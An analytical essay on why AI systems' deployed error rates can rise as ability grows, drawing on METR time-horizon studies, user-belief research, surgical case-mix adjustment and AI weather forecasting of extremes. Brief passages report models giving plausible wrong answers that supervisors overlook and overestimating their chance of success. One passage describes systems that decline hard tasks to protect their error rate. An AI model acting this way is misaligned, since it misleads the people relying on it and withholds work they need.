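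Human success rates can be surprisingly low on longer tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the same software tasks as AI models for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study by the evaluation organisation METR. The professionals succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks lasting a few seconds, but in 286 of 558 attempts at longer ones. A 50% success rate would be far below the professionals' rate on the short tasks, but about equal to their overall rate on the longer ones.

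The relevant baseline, though, is the person who would otherwise do the work. METR's contractors came to each task without any background. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix real problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A system that matches a newly hired contractor may therefore be well below the standard of a colleague who knows the code.

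### Error rates and harm

Expected harm is the number of tasks times the failure rate times the average cost of a failure. Suppose that in the opening example a failure costs $1,000 on a routine task and $10,000 on a new one. The old system's 5 failures cost $5,000 and the new system's 13 failures cost $121,000. Harm is about 24 times as large, although the error rate rose by less than a third.

Whether anyone is worse off depends on whether people did the new tasks before, and how often they failed. If people did them and failed at 30, those failures cost $300,000, and the switch has reduced total harm from $305,000 to $121,000. If nobody did them, total harm has risen by $116,000, which has to be weighed against 88 new successes.

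By the formula above, people would demand more reliability when failure is more expensive, but expected harm need not fall. Suppose a task with a gain of $10,000 and a loss of $40,000 just meets its threshold of 80%. It fails 20% of the time, so the expected loss is $8,000. If the possible loss is $990,000 instead, the threshold is 99%, and a task that just meets it fails 1% of the time, for an expected loss of $9,900. The error rate is twenty times lower, yet the expected loss is higher. At the threshold the expected loss always equals the expected gain, so people who follow the rule will accept expected harm up to the size of the expected benefit.

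The total number of failures also depends on how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty. If the number of tasks grows with difficulty *d* as e^*d*, each added unit of ability multiplies both the assigned tasks and the failures by 2.7, so the error rate stays at 10.7%. If tasks are spread evenly across difficulty levels, the number of failures barely grows after the first few units of ability. Harm can still rise in that case, even with an error rate close to zero, if failures on harder tasks do more damage.

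### Longer tasks at the same failure rate

METR's best-known measurement has a constant failure rate built into it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes human experts, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* (here) is the model's time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. This is the delegation model's success formula, with *c* = *β* ln *h* and *d* = *β* ln *t*. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its later model o3 had one of 110 minutes. Each fails half the time at its own horizon, so someone who looked only at that failure rate would see no progress between 2019 and 2025.

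METR chose the 50% point to set a scale, so time horizons are not evidence that people delegate up to a fixed failure rate. But they do give the model's units a meaning. Horizons at 80% success were 4 to 6 times shorter than those at 50%, which implies a *β* of roughly 0.8 to 1. If *β* is 1, each unit of difficulty makes a task about 2.7 times as long. If the number of tasks also grows as e^*d*, tasks would be equally common at every length, with as many taking between 10 and 11 hours as between 1 and 2. If tasks are instead spread evenly over *d*, longer tasks would be rarer, with as many taking between 10 and 20 hours as between 1 and 2. Finding out which distribution is closer to the work people have requires data on that work, because time horizons contain no information about it.

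The same conversion shows how slowly the average error falls in the favourable case. If the easiest task takes a minute, an ability of 6 corresponds to a 50% horizon of almost 7 hours, and an ability of 12 to about 2,700 hours, which is more than a working year. Reducing the average error from 4.8% to 2.1% takes a 400-fold increase in the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A 400-fold increase would take about five years at the slower rate and about two at the faster one.

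However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming a straight-line relationship and found that 2-minute tasks were about as difficult for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

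The latest values are also very uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that it has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they take people. A colleague of hers says in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks.

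The growth rate is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis included failed human attempts, which METR leaves out.

The 50% figure can also be misleading about individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a user could recognise the first third in advance and assigned only those tasks, the deployed error rate would be close to zero. The delegation model doesn't account for this because it gives every task of the same difficulty the same chance of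 failure. With good enough information about individual tasks, people could extend a system's work and lower its error rate at the same time.

METR designs tasks that a program can score, so even the longest ones come with feedback. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty and a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, which supports the third premise. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner tasks.

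METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Everyday work may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

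### Surgeons with the riskiest patients

Patient death rates can mislead about a surgeon's skill in the same way that error rates in deployment can mislead about an AI's ability. Suppose an average heart surgeon loses 2% of low-risk patients and 15% of high-risk ones. A more skilled surgeon loses 1% and 10%, so other doctors send her their riskiest patients. If she operates on 100 patients of each kind, 11 of the 200 die, or 5.5%. An average surgeon who operates on 200 low-risk patients loses 4, or 2%, so the more skilled surgeon's death rate is nearly three times as high.

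Case-mix adjustment corrects for this by comparing a surgeon's deaths with the number expected for the same patients. Average surgeons would have lost 17 of the skilled surgeon's 200 patients, so her ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.65, compared with 1 for her colleague.

The adjustment matters more if a hospital or a government publishes the results. With unadjusted rates, the skilled surgeon could cut her published death rate from 5.5% to 1% by turning away every high-risk patient. If those 100 patients went to average surgeons, 15 would die instead of 10. Adjusted rates weaken this incentive but may not remove it, because a formula can only account for recorded risks. If she notices that someone is frailer than the patient's records show, she can still protect her score by refusing to operate.

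A company that chose between AI systems by their raw deployed error rates would likewise reward developers whose systems declined difficult tasks and left them to people who do worse. The remedy is also the same in principle. In the opening example, someone could run the old system on the 100 new tasks. If it failed at 30 of them, it would be expected to fail at 35 of all 200 tasks. The new system's 13 failures would give it a ratio of 0.37, so the apparent decline would be a large improvement.

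Without such a comparison, a rising success rate is also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents raised their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. But according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also warned that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

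The mix of tasks also affects studies of individual failures. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later model o1. They classed 16 of o1's failures as giving up too early, compared with 8 of GPT-4's. But o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and the higher count isn't good evidence that it gives up more readily.

Case-mix adjustment is easier for surgery than for uncharted work assigned to AI, because a surgeon's expected death rate comes from the records of many earlier patients with similar risks. A task without precedent has few or no such records, and running an older system on it helps only if somebody can tell whether the answer was right. The adjustment therefore works well for the insurer's unusual claims, which will eventually have known outcomes, and poorly for a policy that a government can try only once.

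## When people misjudge what a system can do

The people in the delegation model know a system's chance of success on every task, whereas real users have to guess. If users overestimate the system's ability by one unit and keep their threshold of 80%, they hand over tasks up to one unit harder than they should. The system then fails on 40% of the hardest tasks they delegate, instead of 20%. If the number of tasks grows as e^*d*, the average error rises from 10.7% to 23.7%.

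If people overestimated every system by one unit, the average would be 23.7% at every level of ability. If they overestimated stronger systems by more, the average would rise as systems improved, reaching 43% at an overestimate of two units. If they overestimated stronger systems by less, it would fall. The trend therefore depends on whether people judge stronger systems more or less accurately than weaker ones.

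### Questions chosen on mistaken beliefs

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write a model's performance in deployment as a sum over the questions people choose to ask it. In slightly simplified notation, the sum is

Σ *h*(*x*|*m*) *t*(*x*, *m*).

Here *t* is 1 if model *m* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *h* is the share of the model's questions that are *x*, so the sum is one minus the deployed error rate. A benchmark replaces *h* with *p*(*x*), which is the same for every model.

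If one model correctly answers every question that another does, it can't score lower than the other on any benchmark, but it can score lower in deployment, where people may ask the two models different questions. If people use the better model only for a question it gets wrong, and the worse model only for a question it gets right, the better model scores 0 and the worse one scores 1. This shows only that some choice of questions reverses the ranking, and nobody would deliberately choose questions this way.

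An example from Vafa and colleagues makes the reversal more believable. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the stronger one can do all mathematics. The mistake is easy to make because students usually learn single-variable calculus before multivariable calculus.

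With 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model, user misjudges it | Stronger model, user knows its limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions handed over | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Deployed error rate | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Net value | 100 | −700 | 200 |

The last row assumes a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the ratio at which a 90% threshold is rational. This user would have done better to stay with the weaker model. The insurer's deployed error rate also rose with its newer system, but the insurer could still gain overall.

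### Generalising from a single answer

Vafa and colleagues studied how people form such beliefs through an online survey, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, concentrating on pairs of questions that seemed likely to prompt a revision because most randomly chosen pairs did not.

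The researchers then trained BERT, a small and by then old language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates, and used its predictions in place of human beliefs about eight models. A model scored higher when people were predicted to be confident about questions it got right and doubtful about questions it got wrong. The stricter the user's threshold, the more the wrong answers counted.

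At a threshold of 50%, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model with 7 billion parameters, had the worst, 0.466. GPT-4 still led at 90%, but at 99% it came last with 0.379, and Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. A plausible reason is that a stronger model gets more of the first questions right, and each right answer raises people's expectations for other questions, including some that the model will get wrong.

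The reversal is weak evidence, though. All eight models score within 0.013 of one another at the 99% threshold, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with no margins of error. At that threshold, the score almost entirely reflects how much the simulated users doubted a model, on average, on questions it gets wrong. They gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. A user who insisted on 99% wouldn't delegate a question on those odds, so the score is only indirect evidence about error rates on the questions people would delegate. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and the ranking may not hold for the models of 2026.

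A smaller follow-up by Vafa and colleagues suggests why people misjudge these systems. It used questions on school chemistry and logical deduction to compare people's predictions about language models with their predictions about other people. The more confident respondents were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person was right. The connection was less clear for language models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of human and AI performance, argues that human experts typically know the limits of their competence in a way that current models do not. People who are used to experts hesitating near those limits may take a fluent answer as a sign that the question is within the model's competence.

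### Failures that are hard to see

An earlier experiment measured how such a misjudgement can affect performance. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) compared management consultants who worked with and without AI. AI helped them considerably on some realistic tasks, but on work outside the system's range, using it lowered performance by an average of 19 percentage points, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management. The boundary between the two kinds of work was not obvious.

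The researchers chose the tasks, so the 19 points measure the harm from using AI on the wrong task, not how often consultants would do so on their own. *Organization Science* formally published the study in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). Peer review adds some confidence in the result, but the consultants used a system from 2023.

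In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Newer models gave more correct answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers much more often where early models had avoided the question. Human supervisors often overlooked the errors on difficult questions.

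Zhou and colleagues counted any text that failed to answer the question as avoidance, whether deliberate or not, including irrelevant continuations. Even from nonsense, a user can tell that the model has failed. Suppose an early model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and avoids 50. A later one answers 70 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and avoids 5. The later model is much better, but a user who acts on every answer will act on 25 wrong ones instead of 10, and the share of given answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 26%.

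The models were also unreliable on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Nobody used the earliest models for addition because they failed at it so often. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people might start using them as calculators and then find that one fails at "Add 3913 and 92".

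More recent results are better on this point, at least in one field. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that current models got nearly all of its structured questions right. The errors were concentrated in the hardest questions, which required reasoning with probabilities or involved scientific knowledge that was still changing. Users who expect trouble with hard questions would therefore be roughly right. But different models made identical errors on these questions, so someone who checked one model's answer against another's could get the same wrong answer twice.

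A model's failures can also depend on luck. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed entirely on at least one other. Someone who had watched only one good run could not have known this. Users in the survey by Vafa and colleagues mistook success on one question for ability on another, but here even success on the same task could mislead.

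### Reliability for a particular user

Other people's experience with a system may be a poor substitute for one's own. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) borrows the operational profile from software engineering, which is a list of the demands a user makes of a system and how often each occurs. An assessor weights failures by these frequencies to get the probability of failure, much as Vafa and colleagues do with chosen questions.

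In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose work consists nine-tenths of the first kind would see it succeed 87% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be 59%. Both users have the same model and may both describe their work as reading comprehension. (These mixes are hypothetical, as were the ones in the evaluation.)

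The same reasoning applies to improvements. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Similarly, a new model can correct many errors that a given user would rarely have encountered.

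A user who gives a better model new kinds of work also changes its usage profile. Zhao proposes that developers and buyers state reliability for specified users and conditions, and update the claim when the system or its use changes. The proposal is still a research programme, and nobody has validated the complete method.

### Learning where a system works

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) combines uneven ability and the user's attempts to learn about it in one economic model. Tasks lie along a line. The system knows the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is largest in the middle of long gaps.

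Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Results from tests that sample each span equally will therefore look better than the user's experience. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safer everywhere, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans.

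People who knew which tasks a system was likely to complete could assign it those and avoid the rest. Reliable warnings from the system would also help them choose, but every model that *Blind Spots* (2026) tested overestimated its chance of success before starting a task. Users therefore mostly have to learn what a system can do by trying tasks and checking the results.

In the model, each check gives the user the system's error at one task plus some random noise. The user assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability and always checks the task about which she is least certain. After an initial phase of *t*₀ checks, her greatest remaining uncertainty is at most

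4*σ*²*γ*/(*t* − *t*₀),

where *t* is the total number of checks, *σ*² is the variance of the noise, and *γ* reflects how complicated the pattern of reliability can be. Gans calls this a speed limit, though it is really a guarantee of how much she will have learned by then. The guarantee is strong for a narrow workflow with stable templates, where *γ* grows slowly. It is much weaker for open-ended work, and noisier feedback weakens it further.

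The model's assumptions imply that users will have trouble learning how reliable a system is on uncharted problems, though the model contains no data and Gans doesn't apply it to uncharted problems as such. Gans assumes that checking the system on one task teaches the user nothing about tasks that differ from it by more than a certain amount. If she has no similar cases to check, her beliefs about the system's reliability don't change. If results arrive late, she gets few checks, and if they are ambiguous, her checks are very noisy. If conditions have changed, her checks reflect a pattern of reliability that no longer exists.

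The user's initial beliefs then determine what she does. Gans focuses on cautious users, who avoid tasks they think unsafe and so never discover that a better system can now do them. Trusting users hand over uncharted work and get little or no evidence that they should stop.

### Experience as a correction

One objection is that people learn. The user in the calculus example would soon notice the errors if she checked the answers. If she stopped giving the system single-variable calculus after ten failures, she would have 10 wrong answers out of 210, a deployed error rate of under 5% instead of 33%. The higher success rate of Claude's experienced users, even on comparable tasks, fits this objection. Respondents in the survey saw one answer at a time, while a regular user sees hundreds. Vafa and colleagues accept that people's expectations may change as they understand these models better.

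The reply is convincing for charted work. On insurance claims or household sums, I expect mistaken beliefs about a new system to increase errors only temporarily after it arrives.

 Users find out about most failures of this kind within days or months and can take the work back.

Higher reliability thresholds take more evidence to confirm. A user who needs 99% reliability must see about 300 successes in a row before she can rule out a lower rate with 95% confidence. An insurer that handled 100 claims a day and quickly learned the outcomes would have them in three days, while a government that made one comparable decision a year would need 300 years.

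Experience can also strengthen a mistaken belief. People correct their expectations when they recognise a failure, but on uncharted problems they may accept a plausible wrong answer as correct. Zhao notes that user feedback is selective even in ordinary customer service, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the answers were right.

New versions add further delay. Gans assumes that an update never makes a system worse at any task, so users can keep relying on what they have learned. Zhao cites evidence that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart, so some of that knowledge may become outdated with each release. If a policy takes ten years to produce results, the developer will probably have long since replaced the system that advised on it. The results could still help people judge how far to trust later systems on similar policies, provided that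 those systems fail in similar ways.

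## How greater ability brings new problems within reach of known methods

In the delegation model, each task has a fixed difficulty, which includes how uncharted it is. But whether a problem is charted depends on who is solving it. The deposit letter, for example, was new to the tenant but familiar to the chatbot. If a more able system has learned from more cases, or learns more from each one, some problems that were uncharted for its predecessor are charted for it. People could then delegate stranger tasks every year that are at least as familiar to the system as the old ones were.

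The past decade gives this reply some support. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reproduces a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025. Erdil argues that forecasters go wrong when they expect AI's competence to spread only to tasks similar to those it can already do. He expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has a large data advantage over people, whether or not they resemble what it does today.

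If people assign a system only tasks that have already become charted for it, the new tasks need not be riskier than the old ones. Weather forecasting is a good test of how far this applies, because forecasters find out within days whether they were right.

### Cases from other places

A system can apply what it has learned from related solved cases to a problem that seemed to have none. This works only if such cases exist and unfold in the same way as the new problem.

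In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested transfer by deleting storms from an AI model's training data. The model, FourCastNet, learns to forecast from a reconstruction of the world's weather, in this case covering 1979 to 2015. The researchers prepared five versions of these data, trained five copies of the model on each, and tested the copies on cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the top of the intensity scale.

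| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms removed worldwide | Far too weak |
| Category 3–5 storms removed in the Western Pacific only | Many Western Pacific storms reach Category 5, with less accuracy than the full data allow |
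| Category 3–5 storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Similar results for North Atlantic storms |

Hurricane Lee of 2023 shows how large the failure was. The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm, and Category 5 corresponds to less than about 970 hectopascals (hPa) in these data. Almost all the forecasts from copies trained on strong storms reached that level. The copies trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecasts kept its central pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. The lowest tropical pressure in their training data was 988 hPa. When the researchers started these copies from a storm that was already stronger than that, the forecast pressure rose back towards the range in the training data.

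The same copies were trained on plenty of equally low pressures outside the tropics, but this didn't help, because storms there get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water condenses. Training on strong cyclones from another tropical ocean did help, because they work in the same way. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, copies trained without any strong storms from that ocean did about as well as those trained on everything. All five versions were similarly accurate on ordinary weather, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the failure.

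Transfer may also explain how two AI models forecast heavier rain around Dubai than any in their training data for that area. In April 2024 the area received 60 mm in 12 hours, when the most in the training data for it was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast and AIFS had forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third model, FuXi, had forecast less than 33 mm. Storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers think the two successful models learned from those. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. Retraining the models without the storms elsewhere would have been the most direct test, but it was too expensive.

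Even within one storm, some questions are more charted than others. A cyclone's path depends largely on large-scale winds that are not rare, while extreme intensity is rare by definition. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared newer AI models with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI model FGN forecast location better for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it still tended to underestimate their peak winds, for which the physics-based system stayed closer to the reference data. Paths can be unusual too. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the few that turned suddenly.

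### Theory in place of cases

Physics-based weather forecasts solve equations for the motion of the air. The same equations apply to storms unlike any on record, so the forecasts don't depend on past examples of similar storms. Theory can therefore make up for missing cases and predict what will happen under changed conditions, as long as it still applies. This requires correct equations, good measurements of the starting state and enough computing power. Weather models only partly meet these requirements because they have to approximate processes too small for their grids.

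In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of weather beyond the historical record. Their data for 2020 alone included 162,751 local heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The AI models GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better on average than HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model. But on the records, HRES did better than every AI model at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

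The scoring may explain part of that pattern. Suppose that on 100 days with the same outlook, the temperature averages 38°C and passes the old record of 40°C on 10 of them. A forecast of 38°C is the best estimate of the average every day, but someone who checks only the record days will find it more than 2 degrees too low each time. The AI models in this comparison had learned to forecast averages, while HRES computes one possible course of the weather, including extremes. To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, passed the record, and HRES was still ahead.

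Newer AI weather systems produce a set of forecasts, from which a user can estimate the probability of a record. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues tested two of these systems on heat in 2022. They found that 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based set, compared with 9–17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based system's misses to 9–16%, but that system still scored worse than the AI systems when false alarms were also counted.

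Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond the record* for heat and cold with four AI systems, though their results for wind were mixed. For heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it differs from forecasting the records that do occur. The most extreme level they tested had only 28 heat readings, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. In a separate check of the older AI models, the ranking on temperature records could reverse when the researchers treated a different reconstruction of the weather as the truth.

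*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to the choice of score. Physics-based models typically do better on events that turned out to be extreme, and AI models do better when false alarms count for more than misses. The better choice can therefore depend on what a warning costs. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to older AI models and to HRES. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record levels. But Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that this method fits the recalibration and scores the forecasts on the same data, so the gains may not carry over to future records.

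*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed papers and still gives physics-based models the advantage on record-breaking weather, though it notes that the evidence is narrow. Its formal review excludes preprints, such as those by Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues, whose newer results make it hard to maintain that AI forecasts generally fail beyond local records. These results don't establish that AI can forecast an intensity that appears nowhere in its training data, because a record in one place may be ordinary weather in another.

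The experiment with deleted storms addresses that question more directly, and the dispute over scoring doesn't explain its result. Copies of the same model, trained the same way but on data that included strong storms, did forecast Category 5 storms. The experiment's main limits are that it covers one kind of event and one AI model, which is older than the systems of 2026. Sun and colleagues expect other models with similar training to behave the same way, but they did not test this.

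AI forecasts also depend on theory indirectly. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that AI weather models get their data, starting conditions and benchmarks from physics-based modelling. Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent gains in hybrid systems that combine the two. A general AI system that could use the physics equations itself would have an option FourCastNet lacked, so FourCastNet's failure is not evidence that every AI system must fail in such cases. How much this helps depends on the field, since nobody has equations for voters or investors as reliable as those for air.

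### Simulated cases

A simulator can turn theory into practice cases and give quick feedback on them, if it behaves like the real thing. Chess is easy to simulate accurately because a program that follows the rules is playing real chess.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to produce plausible storms that have never occurred. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but after small changes to the starting conditions, the simulated storm took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and hit the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) applies a similar idea to rainfall, with Hurricane Harvey as the unseen extreme.

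Developers could train AI models on such storms. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists targeted training on simulated extremes among the remedies in its press release on the study by Zhang and colleagues. More capable systems could generate and examine more simulated storms.

Simulators are hard to check in conditions for which observations are missing. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes an AI model that can generate a thousand 66-hour weather sequences ending in the same extreme event, some of which may not be physically realistic. If a simulator makes the strongest storms too weak, a system that practises on it will learn the same error, because the feedback it gets will be fast and clear but wrong, like the feedback that misled the typhoid physician.

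### Checkable parts and small experiments

A system may also be able to split an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts. Each part may have solved cases and feedback even if the whole problem has neither. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right about 90% of the time. With a check that lets the system correct nine in ten errors, that rises to about 99%.

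This works only if correct parts add up to a correct whole. In machine-checked proofs they do, because the program also checks how the steps fit together. But checking the low-level winds and the humidity separately would have missed what was new about the Dubai storm. Each was unusual for the area but within the range of earlier years. Only together did they bring an unprecedented amount of moisture north.

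When there is no known answer to check against, a cheap experiment can provide one, as when the personnel manager hires a few low scorers. Repeated experiments also build up a stock of cases and show whether conditions have changed. Experiments need quick results, tolerable failures and a small version of the problem that behaves like the full one. A city can charge drivers for using one street and learn within weeks how they respond. But many drivers may switch to the next street, which they couldn't do under a citywide charge, so the trial may not show how a citywide charge would work.

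Every weather forecast also serves as an experiment, because forecasters soon see the outcome. Extreme weather is rare, but covering a large area partly makes up for that. If a certain kind of storm hits a given town once in 50 years, a local forecaster may see one in a career. A service that covers 1,000 such towns would record about 20 hits a year, though fewer separate storms, since one storm can hit several towns. Developers of an AI system with many users could pool experience in the same way if they found out how its answers had turned out.

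### Doubt and refusal

A system can also recognise that a problem is unfamiliar and say how unsure it is, or decline to answer. The problem remains uncharted, but this can keep the answer out of the error rate in deployment or bring in someone who knows more.

A system can be well calibrated and still leave users unable to tell which problems to give it. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 unfamiliar problems right. If it assigns 60% confidence to every answer, its calibration is perfect, but the user can't tell which answers to trust. Now suppose it can separate the problems into 50 that it gets right 90% of the time and 50 that it gets right 30% of the time. A user who requires 90% accuracy can then hand over only the first group. The error rate on the problems handed over falls from 40% to 10%, even though the system is no better at solving them.

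The copies of FourCastNet trained on data without strong cyclones forecast Hurricane Lee as a moderate Category 3 storm. Sun and colleagues describe the model as "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". Comparing several models may not help much in spotting such errors. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data.

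The newer systems can give better-calibrated probabilities even for weather that breaks local records. In tests by Wessel and colleagues, heat records occurred about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the uncorrected physics-based system. WeatherNext 2's developers trained it with a score that rewards accurate probabilities, and they had decades of past weather data to score it against.

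The evidence on unfamiliar problems is less direct for language models. Models have improved at similar rates on METR's messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that they aren't improving only at neat problems. But unlike Sun and colleagues, who removed a class of storms from the training data, METR didn't remove any class of problems, so its results can't show whether models generalise better or have seen more similar material.

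Several findings, however, suggest that language models often fail to recognise when a problem is beyond their ability. Zhou and colleagues counted plausible wrong answers, *Blind Spots* reported overestimates, and JEV's confidence was uninformative on prose with no reference answer.

Training could partly change this. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank rewards guessing at any odds. If the test deducted nine points for a wrong answer, a system would do better to leave a question blank whenever its chance of being right was below 90%. Developers can apply such penalties wherever they know the answers. They often don't know the answers to uncharted problems, so they have to hope that caution learned on charted problems carries over.

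### Whether the boundary outruns the assignments

These routes show how yesterday's uncharted problems become charted. The deployed error rate depends on the problems that people assign tomorrow.

Suppose a system has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are uncharted. Its successor charts 80 of those, and people give it 300 new tasks. If 60 of the new tasks are uncharted for the successor, the uncharted share falls from 10% to about 6%. If 110 are, it stays at 10%, and if 160 are, it rises to about 14%. The successor charts the same 80 old tasks in every case, so a list of problems that were once uncharted for AI doesn't show which way the share is moving.

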